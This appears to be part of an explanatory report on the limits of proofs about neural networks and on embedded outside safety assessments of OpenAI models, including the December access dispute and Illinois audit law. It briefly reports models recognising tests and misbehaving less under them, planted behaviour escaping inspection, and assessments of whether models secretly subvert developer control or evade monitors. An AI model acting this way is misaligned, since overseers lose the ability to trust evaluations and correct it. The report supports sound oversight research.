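Even if the largest number, *m*, appears only once, its weight of 10^*m* exceeds the combined weight of the smaller numbers. This argument covers all 16.8 million inputs. It would fail if the weights were 2^*x*. For the input 5, 4, 4, 4, the 5 would weigh 32 and the three 4s would together weigh 48, so the model would answer 4.

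Trained transformers also tend to give the largest number the most weight, but their parameters contain many small irregularities that follow no apparent rule. A short proof can't cover every combination of these irregularities, so it must allow for the worst case of each, even if the worst cases never occur together. The assumed errors add up, so the proof can guarantee only a lower accuracy than the model really has. Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies on models trained from 151 different random starting points. They found that a better understanding of the model made the guarantees tighter, but considered these accumulating errors the main obstacle to proofs about larger models.

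Later work ran into the same obstacle. Wilson Wu and colleagues (2024) studied networks with a single hidden layer, simpler than transformers, that had learned to combine rearrangements of five objects. Their proof ran three times as fast as a test of every input and guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks. But there are only 14,400 possible inputs, so testing them all is already practical.

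Other researchers have proved local robustness, the property used for image networks. Zhouxing Shi and colleagues (2020) studied small transformers that classify reviews as positive or negative. They proved that slight changes to the numbers representing one or two words could not reverse the classification. Each proof covers only one sentence and slight changes to its numerical representation. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10¹⁰⁰ possible prompts of just 20 tokens, and the verifiers used on ACAS Xu already struggle with networks far smaller than a language model.

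### Honesty and harmlessness without a specification

There is no agreed specification for what people most want from a language model, so a faster verifier would not be enough. To prove that a model is honest on every prompt in a set, an auditor would need a formula that decides whether any given answer is honest.

The simplest formal definition of honesty would require every factual statement to be true. Checking this would take a complete list of truths, and the definition would fail a model that made an innocent mistake and pass one that always replied "I don't know". People usually call a statement dishonest if the speaker believes it to be false, so a better definition would have to identify what a model believes from its internal activity. The steering vector in *AuditBench* was derived from honest and dishonest answers, but adding it made models confess to faults they did not have,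 so a proof based on it would not have established honesty.

Harmlessness depends even more on circumstances. The same explanation of a poison can help a doctor or a murderer, and the prompt may not show which one is asking. People also disagree about what counts as harm. *AuditBench* lists concern for animal welfare as a problem behaviour because the model withholds information from users who might hurt animals, but some people would call that harmless or even admirable.

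Developers can replace the missing formula with a second model that grades answers, as *AuditBench* did to decide whether a guess was right. A proof that no answer ever gets a bad grade would then inherit all the grader's mistakes. Developers can also prove narrower statements about the ordinary code around a model, for instance that the code never makes a payment above £1,000 without a person's approval, whatever the model writes. Such a guarantee is useful, but it doesn't cover the model's aims.

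Theory also shows that some planted behaviour can escape inspection even by an auditor who has the full weights.

### Outside assessors at OpenAI

Outside auditors of the leading commercial models have usually had far less access than the teams in these experiments. Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, Apollo Research, a British organisation that tests models for deception, had access to a near-final version for three days. Apollo could read the model's written reasoning on only two of those days.

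Short tests of this kind are becoming less informative because models increasingly recognise them. Apollo Research found that the model Argon misbehaved much less than its predecessors, but was less confident in this finding because the model often mentioned that it might be in a test. When asked whether it was being evaluated, the model greeted the evaluators reading its reasoning.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) adds two objections to testing only the final version. A company may use a model internally long before its release, and a dangerous model could do harm in that period. Safety also depends on the company's monitoring and procedures, which outsiders can't examine by sending prompts. Apollo proposes placing evaluators inside the company with the same access as employees.

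The companies accepted this idea, at least in principle. Anthropic pledged to give independent evaluators employee-level access, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made the same pledge on 12 September, according to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Ten days later, OpenAI published principles for outside assessors. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that one principle gives the company time to fix problems before assessors publish them.

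OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named four organisations:

| Organisation | What it assesses | Access |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against OpenAI's intentions, and whether its safeguards would notice | Six people for four months, with selected models, training data and monitoring records |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) so far | Can query versions saved during the run and read records of training, tests and monitoring |
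| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and the exploitation of flawed rewards | Six weeks with a handful of models, their unedited reasoning and selected internal tests |
| Goodfire | Problems in training, studied through the model's internal activity | Researchers inside the company, reporting mainly to OpenAI's own staff |

The four arrangements differ in what they allow. METR can compare a model's behaviour at different stages of training, which should help show when a fault first appeared, but querying a saved version is still black-box testing of that version. Only Goodfire says it will analyse the model's internal activity directly. Its work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it will also publish findings, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks much like contract work. He also relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more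 than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined.

### Who controls access and publication

Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory, states in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends. These staff can ask for more access during the six weeks, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, but OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides equipment and a workspace.

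Transluce controls the text of its report, with two limits. OpenAI sees the report before publication and can ask Transluce to remove intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce also may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although it will have access to at least one. The published report would therefore omit any fault found in such a model, even though Apollo considers internal use one of the most dangerous stages. The full version goes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so someone outside the company's management will see it.

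Apollo's terms are similar. In the passages quoted by Mowshowitz, Apollo says that OpenAI may request the removal of confidential information, even if it is evidence for a conclusion, but may not request the removal of a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) describes Apollo's right to publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work as essential. Transluce has a comparable right, and will report which requests for access OpenAI declined. These rights can't replace missing evidence, but they make it harder for a company to present a narrow assessment as a thorough one, which was the worry behind the term "audit-washing" in the debate about social networks.

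As soon as OpenAI announced the programme, critics compared it with Altman's pledge. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that many safety researchers thought it fell far short. Mowshowitz agreed that it did not fulfil the pledge, but welcomed the valuable work of credible assessors, which OpenAI had accepted voluntarily.

### The December dispute

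In early December, Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, complained publicly that OpenAI was treating "one part of one model's training" as the whole assessment. Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, called this a mischaracterisation of "the initial access we were intending on giving Apollo". *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Chen was also disappointed by what he saw as an attempt to influence decisions during their negotiations.

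The announcement in November had set out four claims for Apollo to assess:

- Training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers' control.
- Demanding tests do not make them attempt it.
- They have not attempted it during internal use.
- Monitors would detect the reasoning behind such an attempt.

Access to one part of one model's training could provide evidence about the first claim, but only for that part. It could hardly settle the third, which requires records of how OpenAI's staff and systems have used the models. If Meinke's description is accurate, the assessment can't reach a conclusion on all four claims. Nightingale, a non-profit safety group, reached the same view in a memo quoted by Faisal, and added that OpenAI had given less access than it promised in November.

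Chen's word "initial" may explain part of the disagreement. OpenAI had planned Apollo's work in two stages and listed the access only for the first, so it could still widen the scope later. But that list already included several kinds of records besides training data, such as flagged behaviour and safety test results. *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Apollo had said even earlier that the pilot's terms did not meet its standards for a credible assessment of this kind. Talks were still under way when the dispute became public.

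Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) had warned in September that such programmes might achieve little if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if companies ignored their findings. The dispute is about access, and it shows the weakness of a voluntary arrangement, in which the company being assessed can settle a disagreement about scope by refusing access.

### Annual audits in Illinois

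Illinois law will require large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later.

The law firm DLA Piper (2026) quotes the act as requiring "an independent audit of compliance" with its section on frontier AI frameworks, the documents in which developers set out how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. The auditor must report whether the developer complies with that section. The law firms Wilson Sonsini and Morrison Foerster (in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*) describe the same scope. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes a broader audit of the act's obligations in general, but the wording DLA Piper quotes supports the narrower reading. According to Skadden, the auditor must also assess the company's internal controls and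 have technical expertise in AI safety.

This is mainly a governance audit. Under the quoted wording, the auditor must check whether a developer follows the rules on frameworks, but does not have to search its models for hidden aims. If the developer commits to such a search in its framework, the auditor would presumably have to check that it took place, so the auditor has less to check when a framework contains fewer commitments.

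The act is stronger on access. According to Wilson Sonsini, developers must give auditors all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of published documents. An auditor in Illinois will therefore have a legal right to material that Transluce and Apollo can only request. Whether those materials include a model's weights will probably depend on what the developer's own framework says about testing them.
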